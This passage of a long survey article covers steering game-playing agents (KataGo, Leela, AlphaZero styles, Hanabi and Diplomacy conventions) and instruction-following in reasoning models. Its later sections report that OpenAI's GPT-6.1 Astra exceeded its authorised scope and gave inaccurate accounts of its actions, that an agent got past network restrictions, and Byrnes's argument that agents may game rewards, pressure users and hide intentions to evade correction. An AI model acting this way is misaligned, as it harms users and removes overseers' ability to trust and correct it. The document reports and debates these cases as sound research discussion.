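b = (2/1,000)·(r + τ if the move is forcing)

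and τ is 200 in Gomoku and 1,000 in Go. Blocking a row of five in Gomoku has r = 1,000, so b is 2.4 and the prior's weight grows elevenfold. If the network gave that move 2.5% and no other move had a tactical score, its new prior would be 22%. The harder version removes every non-forcing move whenever a forcing one exists.

Both versions act only at the root of the search. They change neither the reward nor the network's input, so the network can learn the habit only from the visit counts and the positions that come up in the games. Li and colleagues switched the module on or off separately in training and testing. The table shows how often the programs found a necessary defensive move with 32 simulations.

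| Module in training | Module in testing | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Off | Hard | 100% | 99.4% |
| Soft | Off | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Hard | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| Hard | Hard | 100% | 99.6% |

The near-perfect results with the hard version are unsurprising, since it leaves the program almost no other moves to play. The rows with the module off in testing show how much the network retained. Training with the hard version kept 15% of the improvement that the module gives an untaught network in Gomoku, and 34% in Go. Researchers usually report an improved search by comparing results like those in the first and last rows. Here they would have attributed the whole difference to the new program, without showing that most of it disappears when the module is off.

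The soft version taught the habit about as well as the hard one, so the network can learn it without having the alternatives removed. But the soft version was much less reliable at enforcing the habit during play. On unfamiliar Gomoku positions, its reliability fell from 97.4% with the untrained network to between 55% and 61% by the end of training. As the network concentrated its priors on fewer moves, a limited bonus could no longer outweigh them. For example, multiplying a prior of 0.1% by eleven gives only about 1%.

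The defensive skill the network kept was also tied to familiar shapes. In one Gomoku run, the network trained with the hard version found 17.3% of the defences in positions like those the designers had used in development, while the untaught network found none. In types of position the designers had not used, the rates were 4.5% and 3.2%. Retraining KataGo on rings similarly worked against the known attacks but often failed against variants.

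The Go programs in this study are very weak. Each trained on about 1,300 games, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero's chess run, and Li and colleagues did not measure playing strength. Each condition had only three training runs, too few for reliable error estimates.

A forced defence is also hardly a "style". Blocking a row of five helps a player win, so the bonus and the reward favour the same move, and stronger self-play would presumably discover it without a bonus. A habit that loses games would be a harder test, because the search would tend to overrule it and, if self-play continued without the bonus, the training targets would push it out of the network. Li and colleagues switched the module off only for testing and did not continue training without it.

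### One network with ten styles

Zahavy and colleagues changed the reward as well as the input. Their version of AlphaZero has one network that plays chess as ten different players. Extra input grids tell it which player it is, and that choice applies throughout the search. Player 0 receives only the usual reward for winning. Each of the others maximises a mixture of winning and being different:

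(1 − λ)·(diversity reward) + λ·(game result)

The diversity reward compares where the players' pieces tend to stand. For each player, the program keeps an average board ψ, which records how often each kind of piece occupies each square, along with castling rights. If φ is the board after a move, the reward for player i is

(1 − (D/ℓ)³)·φ·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

where j is the player whose average board is closest to player i's, D is the distance between the two averages and ℓ is a target distance. The product φ·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ) is large when the pieces stand where player i puts them more often than player j does, so small differences between players grow. At half the target distance the factor in front is 0.875. At the target it is zero, which leaves the player free to concentrate on winning, and beyond the target it turns negative and pulls the players back together.

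The players developed different habits. One usually advanced its g-pawn to prepare to place its king's bishop on the long diagonal, and another castled late and sometimes queenside. Across 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position with 400 simulations and 1.65 with 100,000. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that strong play may leave less room for variety, or that the diversity is tuned to the 400 simulations used in training.

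Variety didn't reduce playing strength. In a match from 74 openings, most of the ten players were stronger than ordinary AlphaZero retrained with the same number of games. Player 0 beat AlphaZero by about 30 Elo points, possibly because Player 0 had trained against more varied opponents. Choosing the best player for each opening raised the lead to 50 points, but that choice relied on results from other games against the same opponent from the same opening. The openings were also deliberately lopsided to reduce draws, so the gap may differ in normal games.

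The player number lets a user choose among styles that nobody specified in advance. A user can select player 5 and reliably get its style, but has to study its games to find out what that style is. The reward only encourages the players to differ in where their pieces stand, so it can't be used to train for patience or aggression. If none of the ten players is patient, the user can't request patient play.

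### What the controls cost, and what has no setting

Measured effects on playing strength are available for only some of these controls. For the others, the table lists the trade-off each setting allows.

| Control | Acts in | Must exist before training | Cost or gain in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's score term | Training and play | Score output | Accepts up to about 2.9% risk of a narrow loss for five more points |
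| Leela's moves-left bonus | Search | Game-length output | Up to 1.5 percentage points of winning chance per bonus, by default |
| Leela's contempt | Search | Separate win, draw and loss outputs | Overplay at high settings |
| Karvonen's skill vector | Activations | Human games at many levels | From −490 to +23 Elo from the normal start |
| Li and colleagues' root bonus | Search, in training or play | Nothing in the network | Not measured |
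| Zahavy and colleagues' player number | Training and play | Player input and diversity reward | +30 Elo for player 0 |

The Elo figures can't be ranked against each other, because Karvonen's models faced a beginner-level engine and the ten players faced AlphaZero.

Developers turned margin, speed and drawing chances into settings fairly easily, because every self-play game records them. They only had to add an output that predicts them and train a new network. Self-play games don't show which positions confuse a club player, which mistakes are typical at a given rating or which games are instructive. Leela's contempt setting uses a general estimate based on ratings instead, so it can't account for a particular opponent's weakness in endgames. An engine would need data from learners to set useful problems for them.

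A developer could add a bonus to the search, without retraining the network, for anything a program can calculate from the board, such as whether the queens are still on. But the search would count the bonus only in positions it reaches, and a network with no output for that feature could not predict whether the queens will come off ten moves later.

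## Hanabi and Diplomacy: self-play and human partners

AlphaZero can beat an opponent who doesn't understand its moves. But in a cooperative game, a move often helps only if the partner understands it, so a program and its human partner need shared conventions. Nobody can choose which conventions a program learns through ordinary self-play. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances.

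### Why self-play picks arbitrary conventions

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a value, the best average result that a player can guarantee against any opponent. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone, and each gets exactly this value. A game may have several equilibria, but a policy from one guarantees the value against a policy from another. Two perfect chess programs from separate training runs would therefore do as well against each other as against copies of themselves.

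Cooperative games don't have this property. Suppose two players each pull lever A or lever B without communicating, and both get 1 point if they choose the same one. If the partner pulls A with probability p, then pulling A earns p on average and pulling B earns 1 − p. If random starting weights put p at 0.51, A earns slightly more, so training raises p, which increases A's advantage, until both players always pull A. If p starts at 0.49, the same process leads both players to always pull B. Each program scores 1 with its own copy, but a program that learned A scores 0 with one that learned B.

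*ConventionPlay* (2026) turns this into a definition. Let J(π, π′) be the average score when policies π and π′ play together. The two policies share a convention if this score is at most a small margin ε below the lower of their self-play scores, J(π, π) and J(π′, π′). They follow different conventions if it is at least a larger margin δ below. Self-play measures only J(π, π), so it can't detect whether two policies share a convention. A later version of *ConventionPlay* lets one adaptive policy belong to several conventions, and notes that some conventions score much higher than others.

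More self-play training doesn't help the program play with people, because it already scores perfectly with itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. If a cooperative game let players exchange free-form messages, an agent trained from scratch would almost certainly not end up using English.

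### Hanabi with unfamiliar partners

Hanabi's deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. Together they build each colour up from 1 to 5 and score a point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or rank. Three wrong plays end the game.

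A hint that a card is green may also mean "play it", if both players know that convention. According to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), people do well even without agreeing on conventions first.

Hanabi agents trained separately by self-play can develop incompatible conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with the same self-play method, varying the network design and random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

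Other-play changes the training objective to

maximise the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ

where π¹ and π² are the two players' policies and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Suppose there are ten levers, nine worth 1 point and one worth 0.9. Relabelling can shuffle the nine, so a player who always pulls the same one matches a relabelled partner one time in nine and averages 0.11. No relabelling moves the odd lever, so two players who pull it always get 0.9. Self-play would never choose it, because it pays less.

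In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them separately for each player during training. "'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" also tests an extra task in which the network predicts whether cards are playable, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training | Score with own copy | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
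| Self-play and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The prediction task alone helped more than other-play alone, possibly because it encourages agents to rely on what they know about the cards. Other-play also can't prevent conventions that treat all colours alike, and one agent still used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an agent trained on both and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design, so a good score with such agents doesn't guarantee a good score with people.

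Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents instead found transformations that preserve the expected score, and training with these transformations also improved play with separately trained partners.

### Removing conventions and adding them back

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) starts from a policy π₀ that plays at random. It then trains a new policy, π₁, to interpret its partner's past actions as if π₀ had chosen them, but on the assumption that both players will follow π₁ from then on. A random player's hint carries no hidden meaning, so "green" means only that the card is green. The agent can still learn to give useful hints, because it is trained as if its partner will act sensibly on the facts they reveal.

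This rule has a unique solution for a given π₀ and amount of randomness in the choice of actions. The interpretation of past moves is fixed in advance, so one can work out the best last move, then the move before it, and so on back to the start. Repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀ gives level 2, at which a player can infer something from a sensible partner's choices. Later levels add further steps of inference.

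| Method | With own copy | With separately trained agents | With an imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents score nearly 21 points without any conventions, so conventions add only about three points in self-play. Separately trained level 4 agents lose almost nothing when paired with each other but about seven points when paired with the model that imitates human players, so agreement between training runs doesn't guarantee agreement with people. A developer can choose the starting policy and the number of levels but can't choose what the resulting hints mean.

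Off-belief learning guarantees a unique policy only when players take turns. The lever game can be made turn-based by hiding the first player's choice from the second. But the second player then assumes that the first chose at random, so the nine 1-point levers look equally good. If the policy strongly favors the actions it values most, both players end up picking among those nine at random, which is a unique solution but averages only 0.11 points.

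Researchers can also use the levels to measure human conventions. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) calculate the probability that a play will fail given the hints and the visible cards, then measure how much more often players succeed than this probability implies. On the conventions that people and off-belief agents both use, people did no better than level 2.

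An AI partner's hints can strongly affect how well people play Hanabi. In *The Convention Gap* (2026), people played with one of three AI partners, assigned at random. When they played a card right after a hint, the play failed 30.8% of the time with one partner and 7.6% and 8.3% of the time with the other two.

### Asking for a convention in words

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, let a person choose the convention before training. A language model turns a written instruction into a prior p, which gives higher probability to actions that fit the instruction. In the version based on Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward Q of each action, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

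Q(a) + λ·log p(a)

They first tried this in a small game. Alice sees which of five balls are worth +1 and which are worth −1, and says a number. Bob, who can't see the values, picks up a ball or quits. Each ball he takes goes back with a value of −1. Ordinary Q-learning finds codes that work perfectly but are arbitrary. With the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", Bob learned in all ten runs to take the ball Alice named and to quit when she repeated a number. The instruction doesn't mention quitting, so he learned that part from the reward.

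For Hanabi, one instruction was to play cards when the partner hinted their colour, and another was to play cards when the partner hinted their rank. The language model GPT-3.5 answered yes or no for each possible action after each possible partner move. By the formula, a yes was worth 0.15 points more than a no at the start of training and less than 0.01 near the end. This bonus was enough to make the agents rely mostly on the requested kind of hint. They scored 23.78 and 23.92 when paired with copies of themselves, compared with 23.96 for ordinary Q-learning.

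Ten people then played three games each, one in each condition. A lost game counted as zero, unlike in the other-play test.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

Most of the gain came from losing fewer games. In the games that people finished, these figures imply averages of 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8. The instructed agents were easier to play with only once people knew the convention. No one received a description of the ordinary agent's habits, so the test doesn't show how much a description alone would have helped. That agent mixed colour and rank hints, which would make its habits harder to describe.

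With a simpler wording of the instruction, the language model gave the wrong answer about 3% of the time, but agents trained with it played almost identically. Adding the prior to a Q-learning agent after training barely helped. The agent's score with a partner trained on the rank instruction rose only from 21.13 to 21.30, and its score with a copy of itself fell. A user who wants a different convention therefore needs a new training run.

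### Diplomacy without human data

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Players give their orders at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, but only if the support matches the order exactly, so allies have to agree on which unit attacks and where. In the no-press version, they can't talk, so they have to infer each other's plans from earlier moves.

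In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. Because that version is zero-sum, a human opponent's unfamiliar style was not an obstacle. But an agent trained to exploit DORA won 90.5% of games against it, so DORA had not reached an equilibrium.

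In the seven-player game, the team put one agent among six copies of another. If a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of its centre count divided by the sum of the squared centre counts of all players. Equally good players would average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent built from human games and a short search.

| Single agent | Six other players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
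| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% and 3.2% |
| Agent started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among agents that play like people, while a single SearchBot among DORAs did very badly. Agents from each of the two DORA runs also did badly among copies of the other, so DORA's problem isn't specific to human conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play alone may not be enough to reach superhuman play in the full game.

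The agent that started from human play did much better among SearchBots. The team got the best results only by freezing the network that proposes moves after training it on human data, and by stopping training early. Starting from human data is therefore not enough if further self-play can pull the agent away from human play.

### Penalising departures from human play

The 2022 method keeps the human influence in the objective throughout. The team first trains an anchor policy τ to imitate human games. Each player then maximises

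expected reward − λ·KL(π‖τ)

where π is the player's policy and λ sets the penalty for departing from the anchor. For fixed expected rewards Q, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose one move 80% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.3, and another 20% of the time, for 0.4. The formula gives these policies:

| λ | Usual human move | Better move | Average reward |
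|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 0.322 |
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 40.5% | 0.340 |
| 0.05 | 35.1% | 64.9% | 0.365 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0.400 |

Raising λ makes play more human-like but reduces reward. If two moves earn the same reward, the policy chooses between them in the same proportions as humans do, at any λ above zero.

λ also determines whether an arbitrary convention can survive, because the penalty has to be strong enough to make the convention unstable. In the two-lever game, suppose people pull A 80% of the time, but two programs both start by always pulling B. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives A a probability of only about 0.02%, so the programs stay with B. With λ = 0.5, it gives A 35%. Applying the formula repeatedly to both players raises this probability to 69%, then 89%, and eventually about 96%, where it settles.

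While planning, the team's agent, Diplodocus, draws each player's λ from a range of values instead of using a single one. The range represents a mixture of human-like and more reward-seeking players. Diplodocus then chooses its own move with a low λ, so it plans for human-like behaviour from others while its own play favours reward more.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one bot and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they came first and third in an Elo ranking of all participants.

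### What the human anchor costs

Anchoring to human play makes a program compatible with the people whose games it learned from, without anyone writing down their conventions. It requires many recorded games and may reproduce gaps in human play. If the anchor gives an action zero probability, the formula also gives it zero probability for any λ above zero, however good the action is. In practice, an imitation network gives rare moves small probabilities, so a large enough reward can still lead the program to choose them.

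The compatibility is also limited to partners who play roughly like the people in the data. The 2021 agent that started from human play scored only 3.2% among DORAs. Users can't request a particular convention with λ, which only sets how closely the program follows the anchor. A different style would need different human games, as with Maia, the network that imitates chess players. Hu and Sadigh's method uses a sentence instead of those games, but it only works for conventions that a language model can relate to individual actions.

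### Choosing an equilibrium with the reference policy

A developer can also choose the anchor to reach a specific equilibrium. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tested this in very small zero-sum games whose equilibria are known exactly. One was Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which the first player can, in equilibrium, bluff with the worst card at any rate from zero to one third, if the rest of the strategy matches that rate.

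With a reference policy that favoured no action over any other, self-play settled on a bluffing rate of 0.183. With the reference set to the equilibrium with a bluffing rate of 0.10, it settled on 0.107. Across five games, the average error was 0.007, and the resulting policies were almost impossible to exploit. The effect lasted even though training kept updating the reference to match the current policy. The effect came from the reference rather than the starting policy, since training ended at 0.30 when Leal started the policy at 0.05 and set the reference to 0.30.

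The method had limits even in these games. In one, it was asked for 0.32 but ended at 0.186, which was an equilibrium but not the requested one. Fixed references that were not equilibria made the resulting policies considerably easier to exploit.

All the equilibria in these games are equally good against a perfect opponent, so the choice among them affects the result only against weaker opponents. The choice matters far more in Hanabi, because a partner who follows a different convention can ruin the game. Leal did not test cooperative games, but Hu and Sadigh's prior plays a similar role in them, and it also had to be applied during training.

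## Reinforcement learning beyond board games

Users can give a language model written instructions, whereas AlphaZero has no input for them. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, often on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. A program sets the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the known one. Like AlphaZero's reward for winning, this reward depends only on the result. Such training could therefore make a model less responsive to instructions that the reward doesn't take into account.

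### Copying a decision from one board to another

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play noughts and crosses, a game simple enough for a program to compute the best move in every reachable position. The models read a description of the board, write out some reasoning and then give a move. The training method samples several answers to each prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score gives equal weight to legality, correct formatting and choosing the best move.

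Training raised the share of best moves from 8.0% to 75.6% in the strongest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. That model forfeited 121 of 160 full games through illegal or unreadable moves before training and none of 154 afterward.

To find what had changed inside the network, Nagar and Tan then mapped the activations of a middle layer in two dimensions and measured how cleanly different kinds of position separated along the map's main axis. Before training, the clearest division was between boards with X to move and those with O to move. The separation score for this division fell from 5,285 to 316 during training, while the score for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330.

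Probes, however, could read whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed perfectly both before and after training. For the strategic situation, such as whether a player must block, the probe scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training apparently changed how prominent the information was without adding any. A check that did not use the map confirmed only half of the shift, because the turn became less prominent but the stage of the game did not become more prominent.

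To find the layer at which the model selects a move, Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of boards. The boards in each pair differ only in the position of one opposing piece but have different best moves. The researchers ran the model on one board and replaced its activations at the last position before the answer with those from the other board. Without this replacement, the model gave the other board's best move in 10 pairs. Replacing the activations at layer 25 of 28 raised this to 66 pairs. Replacing them at layers 13, 17 and 21 made no difference, perhaps because the later layers could still get the original board from the rest of the prompt.

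Activations from an unrelated board carried over that board's move in only 12 of 100 cases. Nagar and Tan take this as evidence that the effect depends on the boards' content and is more than disruption. But if the activations at layer 25 simply held the chosen move, an unrelated board's move should have carried over too. The last three layers may still compare the move with the original prompt, which nearly matches the paired board but conflicts with an unrelated one.

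This kind of copying has limited use for control. It requires a second board where the desired move is the best one, and it acts so late that it almost amounts to replacing the answer, much like editing the next-action channels in the Sokoban network.

Nagar and Tan also tried to steer the model along the direction that separates X's turn from O's. X's moves are numbered 1 to 9 and O's 10 to 18, so steering towards the other player's turn should make the model answer with a number from that player's range. It never did, at any of six layers or at any strength. Random vectors of the same length disrupted the answers at extreme strengths, so edits of this size can affect the output.

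Here, unlike in the gridworld, the boards differ and the direction distinguishes the two turns. But the prompt also includes whose turn it is, and later layers can read it again, so changing one copy of the information in the middle of the network may have no effect. The maze agent likewise seemed to track the cheese in more than one way. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model does not compute its move from the direction that training had reorganised. They steered only along the turn direction, which had become less prominent, and not along the direction for the stage of the game.

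The model's written reasoning also did not reliably explain its moves. On a board with one O and six empty squares, it described two Os and one empty square but still chose one of the best moves. Correcting the description might therefore not change the move. These models are tiny by current standards, and Nagar and Tan don't extend their conclusions to the largest ones.

### Instructions that the reward leaves out

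In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, follow instructions attached to mathematics problems. An instruction might limit the length of the answer, forbid capital letters or require a particular closing phrase. The test has 420 prompts with one to three instructions each, and a program checks the responses. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on 50.71% of the prompts.

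The ranking does not show whether reinforcement learning caused the failures. Two models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, were trained with reinforcement learning and scored 43.81% and 40.24%. A model of the same size trained only to imitate another model's worked solutions scored 42.62%.

Fu and colleagues therefore trained four models themselves, rewarding correct mathematics answers. The table shows the results of reinforcement learning without a prior imitation stage.

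| Model | Instructions followed, before | Instructions followed, after | Mathematics score, before | Mathematics score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% | 9.52% | 1.21% | 14.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% | 10.48% | 13.59% | 28.39% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% | 8.33% | 18.91% | 24.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% | 7.85% | 20.68% | 32.61% |

All four models got better at mathematics and worse at following instructions. But the drops in instruction-following were 2, 23, 4 and 8 prompts out of 420, so only the drop of 23, for Qwen2.5-7B, is clearly larger than chance would produce. Training that model to imitate worked solutions lowered its instruction-following score even further, to 7.86%. The damage is therefore not specific to reinforcement learning, and may come from any training that concentrates on solving mathematics problems.

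Fu and colleagues undid much of the drop in Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following by adding a bonus of 0.1 to the reward when the model marked off its reasoning from its answer. The model then followed all the instructions on 14.52% of the prompts, although its mathematics score was 24.80%, compared with 28.39% without the bonus. The bonus made little difference to the two Math models. None of these runs rewarded the model for following the user's instructions, which would be the most direct remedy to try.

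Models also seem to follow instructions less well when they reason for longer. Fu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on the length of its responses. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), it followed all the instructions on 19.05% of the prompts and scored 28.73% in mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000, it followed all the instructions on only 14.29% of the prompts but scored 39.82% in mathematics. Instruction-following did not decline steadily between these two limits, however.

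Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 43.81% to 59.29%, but lowered its share of correct answers from 70.00% to 63.81%. This suggests that the distance between the instruction and the answer causes part of the problem, and that users can recover some control without retraining the model.

Some models rarely solve the problem and follow the instructions in the same response. Fu and colleagues also cite this as evidence of a trade-off, but it can happen without one. Qwen3-0.6B follows all the instructions on 27.86% of the prompts and solves 32.14% of the problems. If the two were unrelated, it would do both about 9% of the time, only solve the problem 23% of the time and only follow the instructions 19% of the time. The experiments that changed the training or the prompt are better evidence of a trade-off.

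*ReasonIF* (2025), a later test from Together AI and Stanford University, checks whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as which language to reason in or how long to reason. Scores were even lower than in the earlier test. The highest among several open models was below 25%, and scores fell further on harder tasks. The result agrees with the finding that reasoning models often ignore such constraints, but testing finished models does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Both tests used models from 2025, so their scores may not apply to current ones.

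### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a much more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission or used external tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that this deceptive behaviour was more common than in the model's predecessor.

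The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within the authorised scope.

A reward for completing tasks could produce both changes, because it would favour a model that works around an obstacle over one that stops to ask. But the reports don't establish that reinforcement learning was the cause. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause of the regression. The reports also give no test scores, so they don't show how often the model exceeded its scope or how much persistence OpenAI would have to give up to prevent this.

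### A reward that users can adjust

Language models learn much of their behaviour from human text before any reinforcement learning begins. David Silver, lead author of the AlphaZero papers, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose relying far less on human data. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that an agent trained on human judgements can't discover strategies that the people judging it fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over months or years from the effects of their own actions. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a superintelligence that keeps learning and discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself.

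Outside board games, reinforcement-learning agents need a reward that does not come from a game's rules. Silver and Sutton suggest measurements from the world, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a person's heart rate. They acknowledge that rewarding a single fixed measurement would not seem to let users steer the AI towards whatever behaviour they want.

They propose making the reward adjustable. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output a single number as the reward. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's later feedback would change how it combined them. The agent would maximise the current reward, while a slower process adjusted the reward to increase the user's satisfaction.

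A simplified example shows how this could work. Let the reward be

w·(thousands of steps a day) + (1 − w)·(hours of sleep a night)

Suppose the agent can get the user to take 8,000 steps and sleep eight hours, or to take 14,000 steps and sleep five. With w = 0.5, the first plan earns 8 and the second 9.5, so the agent encourages late-night walks. The user complains of tiredness, and the slower process lowers w to 0.2. The second plan now earns 6.8 while the first still earns 8, so the agent switches to the first.

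Silver and Sutton's proposed agent never stops training, so a new reward would gradually change its behaviour while it was in use. This would give users a kind of control that AlphaZero lacks. Silver and Sutton present the idea as a sketch and say that other approaches may also be possible.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement-learning agents acceptable aims, thinks this plan would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement learning. But he argues that nobody knows of a reward function that would make such an agent safe, and that letting users choose among unsafe reward functions does not help.

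His main concern is specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. In one of his examples, the agent attaches the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. Suppose this records 100,000 steps while the user still sleeps eight hours. In the formula above, the plan earns 54 with w = 0.5 and 26.4 with w = 0.2. It beats the honest plan at every w above zero, so changing the weights cannot make the agent prefer real exercise unless the agent ignores steps altogether.

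The designers could add a signal that detects whether the user is wearing the tracker, but Byrnes expects a capable agent to find the next loophole. The user's feedback is also a signal, and he points out that an agent could raise it by pressuring the user. He treats goal misgeneralisation as a separate problem, because even an agent trained on a good reward may learn a different aim, as the maze-solving mouse did.

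Developers already deal with such failures by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. Byrnes accepts that this works today and will keep working for a while, but he expects it to stop once an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as one more obstacle. Such an agent might hide its intentions until nobody could switch it off.

The good behaviour of current language models doesn't reassure him, because they learn to produce the kind of text that people write and so pick up much of people's ordinary decency. An agent that learns almost entirely from rewards would not pick up decency this way, much as Diplomacy agents trained without human games did not learn to play as people do. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), a follow-up by Byrnes, argues that the problem will return in full because developers write reward functions in code, which cannot express an intention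 the way ordinary language can.

The reward Silver and Sutton propose would come from a neural network, so it could in principle respond to a request in ordinary language. Hu and Sadigh's language model played a similar role in Hanabi. In reply to such proposals, Byrnes argues that a learned reward changes the form of specification gaming but does not remove it.

The attacks on KataGo support him on this point. An agent trained to maximise the output of a learned reward network is much like the adversary trained against KataGo, because both benefit from another network's errors. Go has simple rules, yet some of KataGo's errors remained after nine rounds of correction. The comparison isn't exact, since Silver and Sutton's reward would keep changing while the agent learned. Correcting KataGo also took far less compute than training a new attack. Frequent corrections might therefore keep up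 with an agent that finds loopholes slowly, provided that the agent can do only limited damage through each loophole before someone notices it.

Another possible safeguard is to limit what the agent can do. Removing a move from AlphaZero's list works perfectly because the rules specify every move, but no one can list everything that an agent with a computer might do. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The correction worked, but it came after the agent had got past the restrictions.

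Much less evidence supports Byrnes's claim about agents that evade correction. None of the game-playing systems could have evaded it, because their inputs describe a board, a maze or a set of cards and contain nothing about their developers. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its own actions are closer to what he describes, but they don't show that the model was trying to avoid being changed.

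They do count against a more optimistic prediction by Byrnes. In the comments on his post, a reader suggested that developers may have to solve specification gaming anyway to build very capable AI. Byrnes replied that OpenAI's o3 model was dishonest because of a minor problem in its training, which companies would correct in the very near future without new ideas. More than a year later, a newer OpenAI model was less truthful about its actions than the one before it. Either the problem is harder to correct than he expected, or the correction does not last as training changes.

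Silver and Sutton have answered some of these concerns, at least in general terms. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being could notice signs of distress and change course before it did great harm. He adds that making this safe would need an enormous amount of research. In a talk, Sutton questioned why people assume the worst of AI systems that don't exist yet. Byrnes points out that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* itself predicts how such systems will behave by reasoning about their algorithms, and he asks Silver and Sutton to apply the same reasoning to the reward.

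Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable. He argues that people's brains also learn from rewards and most people still care about one another, so some reward function that produces this care probably exists, although he has not found one either.

### Are networks easier to shape than people?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue the opposite in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Developers have full access to a network's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect any measured behaviour. Parents and teachers can only respond to what a child does and hope the response has the right effect on the child's brain. If this is usually enough to raise decent people, developers with far more precise tools should be able to shape a network at least as well.

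Researchers changed the plans of the maze and Sokoban agents by adjusting a few numbers, and they retrained the CoinRun agent with slightly different experiences. These results support the claim about tools, since a teacher cannot do either with a pupil.

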